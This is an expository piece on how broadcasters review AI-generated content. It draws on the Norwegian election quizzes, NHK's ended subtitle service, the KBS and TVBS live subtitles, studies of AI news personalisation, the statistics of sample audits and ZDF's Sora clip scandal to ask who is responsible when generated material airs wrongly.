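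TVNZ is also the only one of the three whose rules single out a subject that requires particular knowledge. Its staff must always seek advice before applying generative AI to *te ao Māori*, the Māori world. Even a senior editor might approve a generated image of a ceremony without realising that it was wrong or offensive.

The BBC's approach depends more on advice. It suits an organisation with many kinds of programme, and it gives programme makers access to specialists. Its weakness is that an editor who sees no problem may never ask for advice.

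None of these systems lets a broadcaster review AI material it does not know about. TVNZ requires local producers to get written approval for generated material that might appear on screen, especially if it involves performers, voices or key visuals. For programmes bought from abroad, it accepts that it cannot know about all the AI used, and only encourages distributors to declare significant uses.

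### Four Norwegian newsrooms in an election

Written rules are easier to find than evidence of how staff follow them. Reisjå and Løvlie (2026), in *The GenAI Catch-22*, followed two large Norwegian broadcasters, NRK and TV2, and two large newspapers, VG and Dagbladet, through the September 2025 parliamentary election. They held 13 interviews with nine people between January and November. They spoke to the manager responsible for AI in each newsroom before and after the election, and to five journalists who worked on the quizzes that help voters find a party they agree with.

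Reisjå and Løvlie chose an election because newsrooms should be at their most careful then. If errors got through during the campaign, they would probably get through at other times too. The quizzes also reached a large audience. Users completed TV2's quiz 918,000 times and NRK's 2.9 million times, in an election with 3.2 million votes.

All four newsrooms had trained their staff and required a person to approve AI-generated content before publication, with any exceptions clearly marked. They differed over how many errors they would accept. Managers at VG and Dagbladet thought their organisations had to become more tolerant, and Dagbladet's manager expected that "some mistakes will happen here and there" while staff experimented. The two broadcasters, which have public service obligations, were less willing to take risks. TV2's manager said two or three errors in every story would not be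 acceptable.

TV2 nevertheless gave its quiz to a student intern, because its experienced political journalists were busy with other work. She had some political experience outside journalism, training in how to assess AI output, and two AI tools that could search the parties' programmes. She asked follow-up questions when an answer looked wrong, but not consistently when it looked right. By her own count, the quiz had four or five errors because she had not checked properly or had got a definition wrong. She would have preferred to do the work by hand, but did not have the time.

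An economics journalist found another fault when the intern sent the quiz round for comments. One AI-generated question used the phrase "working capital", which the journalist recognised as a term that opponents of Norway's wealth tax use to make their case. The intern removed it. She had read the question and seen nothing wrong, so the quiz would have met a rule requiring human approval even with the phrase left in. TV2 corrected the slant because a colleague who knew the subject had time to look and the intern trusted the objection.

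The journalist in charge of NRK's quiz, the most experienced quiz-maker in the study, used AI the least. He had planned to rely on it heavily but found that it made errors, some of them serious, and that correcting them took longer than doing the work himself. By then NRK had added more parties and questions to the quiz, expecting AI to save time but without testing whether it would. That left him with "an insane amount of work".

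At Dagbladet, the journalist asked two AI systems the same questions and checked the facts himself where their answers differed. This catches errors that only one system makes but misses those they share. Colleagues then checked his quiz, but he did not know whether they had used AI. If they had, AI could have been reviewing its own work in what was presented as human approval, much as in the Commission's example of a failed review.

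Clear labels on content made with AI might have helped those colleagues see where to look harder. All four newsrooms began the year with policies that required such labels, but Dagbladet dropped them because AI was involved in so many steps, and VG loosened its wording. None of the four quizzes carried a label.

The newsrooms held back some work they could not review. NRK had hoped to have AI check politicians' claims during live debates, but the system could not pick out the few that mattered. Its manager estimated that a debate might contain 300 claims, of which three were worth checking. NRK also scaled down a project on TikTok videos, partly because nobody could review 10,000 AI-generated fact-checks. At five minutes each, reviewing them would have taken one person about 21 weeks.

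Reisjå and Løvlie describe a catch-22 in which newsrooms need expert staff to check AI, but staff who leave the work to AI may lose their expertise or never acquire it. The study supports part of this argument. At TV2, AI made it seem reasonable to give an inexperienced person a job that needed experience. Ten months of interviews could not show whether experienced journalists were losing skills, and that part of the argument rests on older research about automation.

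The evidence is also limited to what nine people remembered and were willing to admit, and nobody independently checked the published quizzes for errors. TV2's intern may have been more candid than the others. Reisjå was on leave from a job at NRK and had worked at VG, which helped her gain access but may have influenced her view of both. The quizzes were also text that reviewers could check against the party programmes, whereas a generated street scene often has no such document.

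### A record for one shot

TV2's economics journalist improved the quiz, but a sign-off system would also need to preserve what she noticed and why it mattered. The invented record below does this for the flood shot. It includes everything specified in the first draft of the EU code, plus the evidence.

| Entry | Flood shot |
|---|---|
| Version | FLOOD-014, version 3, with the hash of the approved file |
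| Intended use | Documentary, under narration about what residents saw |
| Source | A photograph of the dry high street, used with the photographer's permission |
| Tool | Approved video generator, with its version number and the full prompt |
| Checks made | Water reaches the second church step, as in two residents' photographs. Buildings match the street photograph. A resident confirmed that the street lights were out. |
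| Not established | Whether cars were in the street. The producer removed them. |
| Changes required | Version 1: water too deep. Version 2: recognisable shopfront implied that the owner had ignored an evacuation order. |
| Label decision | "AI generated" icon throughout, with the caption "AI reconstruction based on residents' photographs" |
| Reviewers | Ruth Ellery, picture editor; Tom Hallam, local reporter |
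| Approver | Dana Whitlock, programme editor, who compared the shot with both residents' photographs |
| Date and time | 12 November 2026: review 10:05 to 10:31; approval 10:52 |
| Later changes | Same day, 14:15: vertical crop for phones cut off the icon. Ellery rejected it. 14:40: Whitlock approved a new crop with the icon moved. 16:20: AI enlargement altered a street sign. Ellery rejected it, and the editor enlarged the approved file without AI. |

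The entry on checks records what the reviewers found, because ticking a box beside "water level" takes no more effort than clicking to approve. Anyone who doubts that the water reached the second step can look at the photographs the reviewers used. The next entry lists what the reviewers could not find out, so the approver doesn't mistake a gap in the evidence for a successful check.

Whitlock read the findings and looked at the evidence for the most important one, without repeating the whole review. An editor can do this in a few minutes. If a check had depended on a confidential source, the record could have named the editor who saw the evidence without identifying the source.

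Such a record takes time that a busy newsroom may not have. In the earlier example of five reviewers handling 20 items an hour, adding one minute of paperwork to each 12-minute review would raise the average wait from about 7 minutes to 13. Software can fill in the version, hash, tool and times, so people need to write only the findings and decisions. A newsroom could keep the full record for realistic scenes and cloned voices, and use a single line for a generated background behind the weather forecast.

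## Live and personalised output that cannot be checked item by item

Two reviewers and an editor could examine the flood shot because it was a single shot made before broadcast. Live subtitles, live translation and synthetic commentary reach the audience seconds after the software produces them, so nobody has time to approve them. When a newsroom uses AI to turn one report into thousands of versions for different audiences, it could hold each version for review, but it would never have enough reviewers to check them all.

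### NHK's Chinese subtitles

NHK, Japan's public broadcaster, streams an English-language international channel online around the clock. It began offering automatically translated subtitles in April 2020, and by 2025 viewers could choose among ten versions in nine languages. NHK added Ukrainian on 2 March 2022, less than a week after Russia's full-scale invasion, according to ABU's *NHK WORLD-JAPAN introduces Ukrainian subtitles* (2022). The service generated English subtitles from the channel's audio, translated them with Google's software and displayed the result in real time, according to the AI Incident Database's *NHK ends AI-based multilingual subtitle service* (2025).

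On 10 February 2025, the 4 pm news on NHK, Japan's public broadcaster, covered China's reaction to a summit between Japan and the United States. An NHK employee noticed that the Chinese subtitles mentioned the "Diaoyu Islands in Okinawa Prefecture". Diaoyu is the Chinese name for these islands, which China claims but Japan controls and calls the Senkakus.

Google's system probably used that name because it is the usual one in Chinese text, and Chinese readers would have understood it. The fault was that it contradicted NHK's editorial position, so even a fluent checker who did not know the policy on disputed territory might have approved it.

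The subtitles were displayed in real time, so it seems nobody could have read them before viewers did. Adding a review step would have been expensive. Ten sets of subtitles running all day come to 240 hours of text, which would fill 30 eight-hour shifts, and the staff would between them have to read nine languages.

NHK ended the whole service that day. Staff reviewing the previous week soon found similar mistakes from the past four days, according to the AI Incident Database's *NHK to end multilingual subtitle service* (2025). The service had carried a notice that the translation was automatic and might be incomplete, but NHK did not treat this as an excuse. The AI Incident Database's *Senkaku Islands Referred to as Diaoyu Islands in Subtitles of NHK Report* (2025) records that NHK's president, Nobuo Inaba, said the translations were unstable and NHK urgently needed its own AI system. Such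 a system would give NHK more control over names, but no one would have more time to check the subtitles.

The decision also deprived Ukrainian and Thai viewers of their subtitles because of a fault in the Chinese ones. NHK could have suspended only the Chinese version, but ending them all was reasonable if it could not tell how often the others went wrong.

### What a few seconds can do

A live translation can also go wrong when the software misrecognises the original speech. In April 2026 the South Korean broadcaster KBS streamed the launch of NASA's Artemis II Moon mission on YouTube with AI subtitles. According to The Star's *South Korean TV under fire over profanity glitch in AI subtitles* (2026), when mission control said "Roger, roll, pitch", the software mistook "pitch" for an English expletive and displayed the Korean equivalent. KBS apologised and blamed the similar sound of the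 words, Starnews Korea (2026) reported. The OECD's *KBS AI Subtitle Error Broadcasts Profanity During Artemis II Launch* (2026) reports that KBS also promised stronger filtering.

The Taiwanese channel TVBS took more precautions two months later, when it subtitled a keynote in Taipei by Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia. Huang improvises and switches between English, Mandarin and Taiwanese, often over applause. TVBS compared the speed and error rates of several AI models beforehand and compiled a list of product names and technical terms. It also delayed the broadcast slightly so the software could process more of each sentence before translating it. Some viewers thought Nvidia had produced the subtitles, according to *TVBS deploys AI translation for NVIDIA GTC Taipei keynote* (2026), a press release published by LiveNews.co.nz.

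That was a single event with nine days of preparation, a much easier task than NHK's round-the-clock service. Praise from viewers is also weak evidence of accuracy, since people who need a translation often can't check it.

TVBS used its delay to help the software, but a person needs a longer delay to stop bad subtitles. Suppose the software takes three seconds to produce a subtitle, and a staff member takes four seconds to read it and three more to recognise a fault and press a button. A ten-second delay would be just long enough to keep the subtitle off the air. With a five-second delay, viewers would see it for five seconds.

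A ten-second delay gives a reviewer time to recognise a swear word, but not to check a casualty figure. A delay of several minutes would allow some checking, but sports viewers would hear their neighbours cheer a goal before seeing it.

Restricting the vocabulary prevents some faults without anyone having to react. A list of spaceflight terms could have made the KBS software more likely to recognise "pitch", and a list of banned words could have blocked the expletive if the software still misheard it. NHK could have set the Chinese translation of "Senkaku Islands" in advance. But a fixed name can also cause errors. If a newsreader quoted a Chinese minister saying "Diaoyu", automatically replacing the word would misquote the minister as using Japan's name for the islands.

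Synthetic commentary allows tighter restrictions. A broadcaster could give the system only the official match data and a set of approved sentence templates to fill in with the scorer, the minute and the score. Such a system could hardly invent a foul, but it might still celebrate a goal that the referee is about to disallow, or sound cheerful while medics treat a player who has collapsed. The BBC's AI-assisted match commentaries are text, so a journalist can check each entry before publishing it, but spoken commentary has to keep pace with the pictures.

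Someone should therefore be able to silence the commentary or remove the subtitles without asking permission. This person needs to know the language and the broadcaster's rules, and should work in short shifts because attention to a live feed soon fades. Removing subtitles leaves the programme on air, but deaf viewers and those who don't speak the language can't follow it. A broadcaster could display a notice explaining the gap and restore the subtitles as soon as possible.

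If a fault gets through, staff need to find every other instance quickly. With a searchable, timestamped log of subtitles, they could find within minutes where else a wrong name had been used. They could then correct the recording before more people replayed it, though viewers who had already left would not see the correction.

### One report, many versions

Journalists have always adapted stories for different audiences, and *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom* (Yu, Chi and colleagues, November 2026) examines what happens when AI does it. (This is a different Yu from the one whose team tested image detectors.) The team interviewed 16 media professionals (ten in Germany, four in China and two in Malaysia), including editors, producers, managers and technical staff from public, commercial and state-affiliated organisations.

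The interviewees were fairly willing to let AI change the form of a report (its language, length, format and tone), but they wanted people to keep control of its meaning, including the facts, how they are interpreted and the report's stance. Most were describing what they expected from personalised news rather than what they had seen.

Form and meaning are hard to separate. A producer at a German public broadcaster said that "they opened their shops again" is neutral, but "they could open their shops again" suggests that somebody had stopped the shopkeepers. An editor in China pointed out that shortening a report for social media can remove important context. A reviewer who checked only names and numbers would miss both changes.

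There may also be far too many versions to read. One manager expected that with "a thousand versions or a thousand users", journalists would not be able to look at everything. Reading a thousand versions at five minutes each would take one person more than two working weeks.

Yu and colleagues then tested how well AI preserves meaning. Four models rewrote 12 published articles from Germany, Australia and China for five audiences, including young social media users, older radio listeners and specialists. Each model did this once with a basic instruction and once with an explicit instruction to change only the form and keep the facts, attributions and degree of certainty the same. This produced 480 versions.

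In the first results, an AI evaluator found no omission that changed an article's main idea, and people agreed with it on all 40 versions they checked. The evaluator also looked for information that the models had added or altered, but the paper reports this result only for omissions.

The results were worse for details. A researcher and a journalist had identified 31 points essential to understanding the articles, including central claims, important figures and qualifications. Each article had two to four of these points, and the table shows the share that was kept.

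| Model | Basic instruction | Told to preserve meaning |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 78% | 83% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 73% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 74% | 80% |
| Qwen3-32B | 69% | 72% |

In one case, an article described a German plan to turn vacant buildings into affordable housing. DeepSeek's version for young readers explained the plan's aims but left out that safety requirements would still apply. Its version for language learners included this. An editor could have approved the original article, including that reassurance, and young readers would still not have received it.

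Such losses add up. If an article has three essential points and each independently has an 80% chance of being kept in a given version, only about half of the versions will contain all three.

The versions had to be 120 to 180 words long in English and German, so the models had to cut something, but 150 words leave plenty of room for three points. The measurement is less certain than the table suggests, because software judged whether each point had survived. The software agreed with people on 91% of 103 judgements, but Yu and colleagues had used the same 103 to choose its settings, so that figure is probably too high.

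They also measured how much two versions of an article differed in the essential points they kept:

D = 1 − (points that both versions keep ÷ points that at least one keeps)

Suppose an article has four essential points. If one version keeps the first three and another keeps the first two and the fourth, they share two points out of four, and D is 0.5. The average D ranged from 0.21 for DeepSeek to 0.29 for Qwen. Two people could therefore read the same story from the same broadcaster and learn somewhat different facts.

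Yu and colleagues conclude that approving the original does not guarantee that versions made from it are acceptable. Similarly, under the EU's test of human review, an editor's review of an article does not cover an AI summary of it.

### Approving the system

If people cannot approve every version, they can approve the system that makes them and set limits on what it may do. For its web article about the flood, the broadcaster might set these:

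- The system works only from articles that an editor has approved, and each version links back to its original.
- It may change length, vocabulary and order, but must copy names, numbers and quotations exactly.
- Every version must contain the points that the editor has marked as essential, such as that one resident is missing and that the figure comes from the police.
- It does not rewrite reports on some subjects, such as criminal trials or election results.
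- If a version fails an automatic check, the reader gets the original.

Approval should cover one model and one set of instructions. If the supplier updates the model, the broadcaster needs to test it again, because the old results may no longer apply.

Automatic checks help enforce the limits but make mistakes. Checking three essential points in each of 10,000 versions a day takes 30,000 judgements. If software were wrong as often as it disagreed with people in Yu and colleagues' test, it would get about 2,600 of them wrong. It could hold back many bad versions, but the broadcaster would still need people to audit a sample of the versions it let through.

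### What a clean sample proves

Suppose the system produces 10,000 versions a day. Auditors pick 300 at random, compare each with its original and find no faults. This is encouraging, but a system that gets 1% of its versions wrong would still pass this check about one time in twenty (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049).

In general, the highest fault rate *p* that a clean sample of *n* versions leaves open at 95% confidence is the solution to

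(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

which is roughly 3/*n*. For 300 versions that is 1%, or 100 faulty versions a day. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the sample can't show that. The table assumes that each comparison takes five minutes.

| Versions sampled, none faulty | Highest fault rate still possible | Faulty versions a day at that rate | Auditors' time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 | 8 hours |
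| 300 | 1% | 100 | 25 hours |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 | 83 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 250 hours |

Auditing 300 versions already takes three people a full day, but samples from different days can be combined. Ten clean daily samples of 300 are as good as one of 3,000, provided that the system and the kind of news it handles have stayed much the same. Samples taken before a change of model no longer count towards the total.

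If the auditors find one faulty version among the 300, the rate could be as high as 1.6%, or about 160 a day. They may also miss faults. If they catch only 80% of the faults in the sample, the rate could be as high as about 1.25%, or 125 faulty versions a day, even when they find none.

The calculation also assumes that faults occur independently, but versions of the same article often share a fault. If an article has an ambiguous sentence, the model may misread it in every version. In the extreme case, where an article's versions are either all sound or all faulty, checking ten versions of each of 30 articles is equivalent to checking a sample of 30. Finding no faults would then not rule out a fault rate of about 10%. Auditors should therefore spread the sample over as many articles as possible.

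All these figures depend on what counts as a fault. If losing any essential point counts, the tests suggest that a large share of versions would fail, and a sample of 20 would probably be enough to show the problem. If only false statements count, faults may be so rare that finding them takes thousands of comparisons. An editor has to choose the definition before the audit starts, or it will be tempting to excuse whatever the audit finds.

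### Sampling the risky versions

A purely random sample wastes much of the auditors' time on low-risk items such as weather forecasts. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 daily versions cover risky subjects such as crime, health and elections, and 4% of these are faulty, compared with 0.2% of the other 9,500. Of the 39 faulty versions each day, 20 would be among the 500 risky ones.

| How auditors choose 300 versions | Risky | Other | Faults in the sample, on average |
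|---|---|---|---|
| At random from all versions | 15 | 285 | 1.2 |
| Mostly from the risky group | 200 | 100 | 8.2 |

The second method finds about seven times as many faults for the same amount of work. For a still smaller group, such as reports that name a suspect, the broadcaster could go back to having a person approve every version before release.

The fault rate in the second sample is 2.7%, much higher than the true rate of 0.4% for the whole service. To estimate the overall rate, auditors have to weight each group's fault rate by the group's size. They also learn less about the other versions, because even if a sample of 100 contains no faults, the group could still have a fault rate of 3%, or about 280 faulty versions a day among the 9,500.

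Besides subject, length and automatic check results can also indicate risk. A version much shorter than its original is more likely to have lost something, and one that barely passed the automatic check deserves another look. Audience size matters too, but a broadcaster that sampled only its most popular versions would neglect people who already get less attention. Yu and colleagues' interviewees described or expected automation in overnight news, regional services and minority-language bulletins. Fewer staff will happen to notice a fault there, so each language needs a minimum number of checks.

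Live output can be audited afterwards in the same way, using recordings, but random sampling often misses a rare fault. Suppose a wrong place name appears in five separate minutes of a 24-hour stream. An auditor who reads 60 randomly chosen minutes has only a 19% chance of seeing it. Searching the subtitle log for a list of disputed names would find all five. But a search finds only the faults that somebody has thought of, so a broadcaster still needs random samples to find others.

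### Whether this is still human control

There is a good case that people remain in control of such a system. Approving an AI system, limiting it and watching its output is similar to how an editor oversees a live presenter. The editor chooses the presenter, explains the story and the legal risks, listens, and can cut the microphone, but doesn't approve each sentence. Overseeing the system may also be a better use of time than checking individual items. In an hour, an editor could read 12 versions out of 10,000, or write a rule that prevents a mistake in all of them. An editor and manager at a German public broadcaster told Yu and colleagues that organisations cannot "put 15,000 people in place" to double-check AI's texts. Requiring such checks would often mean offering no service, as happened to NHK's Ukrainian viewers.

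However, the comparison with a presenter is weaker than it looks. A presenter who knows about the dispute can stop before saying the wrong name, even if nobody mentioned it in the briefing. Limits on software cover only the problems that someone foresaw, and KBS is unlikely to have foreseen what would happen to "pitch". An audit also finds a faulty version only after people have read it. The editor who answers for 10,000 versions has seen 300 of them at most. Yu and colleagues warn that journalists can remain formally responsible for decisions they cannot fully see or control.

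The critics are right that setting limits and auditing a sample is not human-in-the-loop review, but it can still be a form of control if an audit can lead someone to change the limits or shut the system down. NHK had that power and used it within hours of discovering the fault, although similar mistakes had been appearing for days. A broadcaster that works this way should tell its audience with a label such as "AI version, our editors check a sample", because "reviewed by our editors" would be inaccurate.

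## Who is held responsible when generated footage airs wrongly

An honest label shows an audience how closely a broadcaster has checked something, but it does not settle who is responsible for an error that airs. In February 2026, the German public broadcaster ZDF's evening news programme *heute journal* illustrated a report on American immigration raids with a clip from OpenAI's video generator Sora. ZDF's rules already required editors to review generated material before it aired. Five days after the broadcast, ZDF recalled its New York correspondent, but it has never publicly said who approved the report.

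### Two versions of one report

ZDF first broadcast the report on Friday 13 February in its lunchtime programme, *Mittagsmagazin*. Correspondent Nicola Albrecht described children's fear of ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. ZDF stands by that version, according to The Local's *German broadcaster recalls correspondent over AI-generated images*.

On Sunday 15 February, *heute journal* ran a slightly shorter version with reworked narration and two new clips. The first seemed to show ICE officers separating a mother from her children, with the words "They take children away from their parents." Sora's watermark was clearly visible. *ZDF*, an early article by the German technology news site heise online, lists other clues, including an invented official crest and a generic uniform.

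The second clip was real but unrelated to ICE. It showed a police officer in Florida in 2022 with a teenager who had threatened a school shooting, according to heise online's *ZDF recalls correspondent after AI fiasco*.

The presenter, Dunja Hayali, had introduced the report by telling viewers that many videos of ICE operations were circulating online: "Not all of them are real, but very many are." After that warning, viewers could reasonably assume the programme had checked the clips it chose.

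### ZDF's changing explanation

On Monday, an X user asked why the report contained a clip with Sora's watermark, in a post reproduced by Brussels Signal (2026), a news site critical of ZDF. ZDF published a correction the same day. ZDF said the generated images should have been labeled, but the label was lost for technical reasons when staff transferred the report.

ZDF then put a new version online, without either clip and with a note that it had changed the video "for editorial reasons". If a lost label had been the only problem, ZDF could have restored it instead. A spokesperson told heise online that the report had shown how real and AI-generated images together create a climate of fear, but the report had not discussed fake images.

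On Tuesday ZDF withdrew the report from all its platforms, and Anne Gellinek, its head of news, apologised on *heute journal*. That afternoon ZDF still said the clip should not have aired without a label and context. By the evening it told viewers that AI-generated pictures of people, events and politics were "not possible in the news sector", according to Briegleb's *The AI images in the "heute journal" are a serious breach*. By that standard, a label would not have made the clip acceptable. On Wednesday ZDF blamed the author's carelessness and insufficient review by the editors.

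ZDF's published rules are consistent with both of Tuesday's explanations. ZDF's *Guiding principles for the use of Generative AI* requires staff to check the content, origin and truthfulness of generated material. It generally forbids generated pictures in news reports, but permits exceptions "within strict limits" if the pictures carry a clear label. ZDF added the paragraph containing this restriction sometime after July 2024, so it is unclear how long staff had known about it when the report aired.

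ZDF recalled Albrecht immediately on 20 February. In a statement quoted in Brussels Signal's *German state broadcaster recalls US correspondent over AI clip of ICE arrest* (2026), ZDF concluded that nobody had properly checked where the Florida clip came from, and that the final editors of *heute journal* should have noticed the AI clip when they approved the report. ZDF also found that Hayali had not known about the errors.

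### The checks that could have caught the clips

| Moment | What would have exposed the problem | What ZDF or others have said |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the clips | Seeing the watermark; searching for earlier copies of the Florida clip | ZDF found that nobody had properly checked the Florida clip's origin |
| Sending in the new version | A list of the shots added since Friday, with their sources | ZDF at first blamed a label lost in the transfer |
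| Final approval | Watching the two new clips closely | ZDF says the editors should have noticed the AI clip |
| The presenter's preparation | Watching the new version | Hayali reportedly assumed it was only a shorter edit |
| After broadcast | Viewers' comments | An X user raised the watermark the next day |

The third check should have been the easiest, because an acceptable version already existed and an editor comparing the two would have had to examine only a few seconds of new pictures. But anyone who assumed Sunday's report was just a shortened copy of Friday's would have had little reason to look again. The misunderstanding attributed to Hayali shows how easily someone can make that assumption.

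A check for AI would have caught only the generated footage, not the Florida footage, which was real but just as misleading about ICE. Tracing where the footage came from could have caught both.

### Who put the clip in

According to ZDF's official account, Albrecht adapted her own report for *heute journal* and used "two video scenes from the internet". Heise online pointed out that ZDF did not explain who had wanted a new version or why.

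Volker Briegleb, a journalist at heise online, found the official account hard to believe. He asked why a correspondent would deliver a sound report on Friday and then falsify it herself two days later. He suspected that the *heute journal* editors had altered the report because the real pictures were not emotional enough.

His question is a good one, but it doesn't show that somebody else added the clips. A correspondent can do good work on Friday and worse work on Sunday, particularly if an editor asks for something shorter and more dramatic. ZDF could see internal records that Briegleb could not, but it also had an interest in placing the fault in New York rather than at its headquarters in Mainz. A sign-off record with a name beside each added shot would settle the matter.

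In leaked recordings of a ZDF staff meeting, editor-in-chief Bettina Schausten told staff that the AI scene had been "knowingly inserted", though with no intention to deceive, according to Statement's *AI Scandal at ZDF Exposes German Public Media’s US Bias*. The article is hostile to ZDF and relies on extracts published by Nius, a frequent critic of public broadcasting. The leak itself seems to be real, since osna.fm's *ZDF Employees Protest After Internal AI Leak, Rally Against Anonymous Insider* reports that almost 600 employees endorsed a staff representative's attack on whoever made the recording.

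If Schausten meant that the person who added the clip knew it was AI-generated, better training in spotting fakes would not have helped, because that person either did not know the rule or disregarded it. In that case, the final editors needed to be told that the clip was AI-generated, and a mandatory question about the source of every new shot would have been more useful than a detector. Someone could still have lied in response, but nothing in ZDF's account suggests that anyone did.

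Elmar Theveßen, who heads ZDF's Washington bureau, defended his colleague at the same meeting: "Not a single word in Nicola's reports was wrong." He argued that the report described something real, because ICE had rounded up children in schools, in restaurants and on the street, and people were afraid. But the sentence about taking children from their parents accompanied a picture of it happening, and viewers would have taken the picture as proof. In Schausten's view, broadcasters must not use AI to illustrate reality "as it might be".

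### What ZDF changed

ZDF announced retraining and a review of its internal processes within days. Its Television Council, which supervises the broadcaster, received a fuller list of measures on 13 March. osna.fm's *Himmler Re‑elected as ZDF Director Amid AI‑Video Scandal, Vows Comprehensive Verification Overhaul* describes plans to teach editorial staff more about AI and verification, rank outside sources in a binding hierarchy, and change approval procedures. ZDF also promised a culture in which staff openly identify and correct mistakes.

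The source hierarchy and the new approval procedures are the most promising measures because they apply to old footage as well as fakes. At the meeting, Nathanael Liminski, media minister of North Rhine-Westphalia, proposed a stricter rule that the news should show only pictures for which the broadcaster has an authentic original. That rule would have kept out the Sora clip, but it might not have kept out the Florida clip, which had an authentic original and the wrong context. It could also exclude a lot of genuine eyewitness footage that reaches newsrooms only as a copy.

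By June, ZDF was describing some of the changes as normal practice. Its report to Germany's state parliaments, *Bericht an die Landesparlamente der Staatsvertragsländer über die wirtschaftliche und finanzielle Lage* (2026), mentions standardised checks of pictures, video and social media material against established criteria. Staff fact-check further where they see a need, and ZDF was preparing more changes. The report gives no figures on how many items the checks stop.

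ZDF had at least one earlier warning. According to The Local, the news agency AFP found in January that a picture ZDF had carried, supposedly of Venezuela's former president Nicolás Maduro after American soldiers captured him, was AI-generated. A manager who learned of that error had a month to ask whether *heute journal* could make the same mistake.

### Four kinds of responsibility

People who argue about who was "responsible" for the clip often mean different things. They may mean whoever caused the fault, whoever could have stopped it, or whoever owes the public an explanation, even if they did nothing wrong. They may also mean whoever is legally liable, meaning that a court or regulator can order them to pay, publish a correction or stop. The table applies these four meanings to the Sora clip, accepting ZDF's account of who added it.

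| | Caused the fault | Could have stopped it | Owes the public an answer | Legally liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporter | Yes, by adding the clip | Yes | Mainly through ZDF | Possibly, but claimants tend to pursue the broadcaster |
| Final editor | Partly, by approving it | Yes | Mainly through ZDF | Possibly, as above |
| Managers | Indirectly, through training, staffing and procedures | Yes, but only in advance | Yes | Seldom in person |
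| Broadcaster | Through its staff | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the report broke the law |
| Tool supplier | It supplied the generator | Only by refusing the request or marking the clip | For its tool, not for the news report | Unlikely in this case |

The reporter and the final editor were closer in responsibility than ZDF's treatment of them suggests. The reporter added the clip, which is a more direct cause than the editor's failure to remove it, but either of them could have kept it off the air. ZDF criticised both but announced a personal consequence only for the reporter, whom it named. It may have dealt with the editors privately, which would be normal in an employment matter, but then the public could not see how they were held responsible.

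Managers are easy to overlook because they act long before the fault. They decide how many editors are on duty and whether a revised report needs a fresh review. Suppose an editor approves 40 items per shift, one in 20 is faulty and the editor misses a fifth of the faulty ones. Each item then has a 1% chance of putting a fault on air, and the chance of at least one such failure in ten shifts is

1 − 0.99⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 98%

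The manager can be almost certain that generated footage will air wrongly on some editor's shift, but cannot predict whose. Replacing that editor with an equally skilled one would not change the probability of such an error. Giving editors half as many items would reduce it to about 87% even if their accuracy stayed the same, and the extra time per item might improve their accuracy.

OpenAI bore less responsibility than it might have because its software visibly marked the clip. The supplier of a detector would bear more responsibility if it had promised that its software caught 95% of fakes and the software then cleared an obvious one. A broadcaster might recover money from that supplier under their contract, but it would still be accountable to its own viewers.

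Legal liability covers little of the ZDF case. The family in the Sora clip is not real, so no one shown in it can sue. The teenager in the Florida clip might have had a claim if viewers could recognise him, since the report put him in a false context. The millions of misled viewers ordinarily have no claim of their own. The EU's labelling duty was not yet in force, and if ZDF merely took the clip from the internet, the duty would not have applied to it anyway. Accountability therefore depends mostly on ZDF's own rules and the Television Council.

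The council's main decision in March was to re-elect the director general, Norbert Himmler, with 48 of 53 votes. Its chair, Gerda Hasselfeldt, called the result a sign of confidence in his leadership, according to EBU's *Norbert Himmler re-elected as Director General of ZDF* (2026). Keeping him may have been fair, since he had not chosen the clip, but it means that the heaviest known consequence fell on the person furthest down the chain.

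### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, calls this pattern a "moral crumple zone." A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that the person nearest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame when something goes wrong, even if they had little control over it, which protects the reputation of the system and its designers.

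One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel went out when the system sent a valve the signal to close. Operators took this to mean that the valve had closed, but it was stuck open. Early accounts emphasised the operators' mistakes, which were real, but they were acting on misleading information from the control room. An editor who sees "no manipulation detected" beside a clip is in a similar position if the software has failed to recognise the output of a new video generator.

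Albrecht only partly fits the concept. According to ZDF, she chose the clips herself, and no complicated machine stopped her from reading a watermark. If editors in Mainz changed her report, as Briegleb suspects, she is a much clearer example. How well the concept applies therefore depends on who inserted the clip, which is still disputed.

It applies better to the kind of review that many newsrooms are now building. Imagine that Dana Whitlock, the editor who approved the documentary's flood shot in the invented sign-off record, moves to a news desk. Managers give her 40 items to review in two hours and a detector that nobody has tested on recent fakes. The detector clears a false scene, she approves it after three minutes, and it airs. The record includes her name but not the names of the people who bought the detector and set her workload, although they had more power than she did to prevent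 the error.

A simple partial remedy would be for the record to also state who approved the detector, when it was last tested, and who set the number of items per shift. An investigator could then trace the decision beyond the person who gave final approval.

### Ben Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, a researcher on algorithms in government, examined 41 policies that rely on people to supervise software in public decisions for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that people generally cannot do what the policies ask, partly because of automation bias. He also argues that the promise of oversight makes people more comfortable with flawed software. Agencies and suppliers can adopt a tool that would otherwise look too risky, then blame the human supervisor when it does harm.

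Green wants to keep people involved in decisions and put the burden of proof on institutions. Under his proposal, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public would then be able to examine that case before the agency adopts the algorithm.

A broadcaster could apply the same test to its own promises. Before announcing that an editor checks all generated material, it would plant faulty items in the review queue and measure how many the editors catch under normal deadlines. If they caught four in ten, managers would have to give them more time, send them less material or stop using generated material in news.

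Green's argument applies imperfectly to broadcasting, because he was writing about decisions such as whether to detain a defendant, where somebody has to decide one way or the other. A newsroom can usually leave out a doubtful clip and lose only a few seconds of pictures, which makes human review safer there than in a court. ZDF's failure also gives only modest support to his first objection. People can easily read a watermark, and the editors seem not to have looked.

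His second objection is stronger here. ZDF's published rule required editors to review and approve generated material. This reassured the public but did not ensure that anyone examined two new clips on a Sunday evening.

### Why a named editor still helps

Neither criticism is a good reason to stop naming the person who approves an item. Somebody has to be able to explain what happened and order a correction without waiting for a committee. If no one person made the decision, an inquiry has nowhere to start, and the broadcaster can blame almost any mistake on a technical fault.

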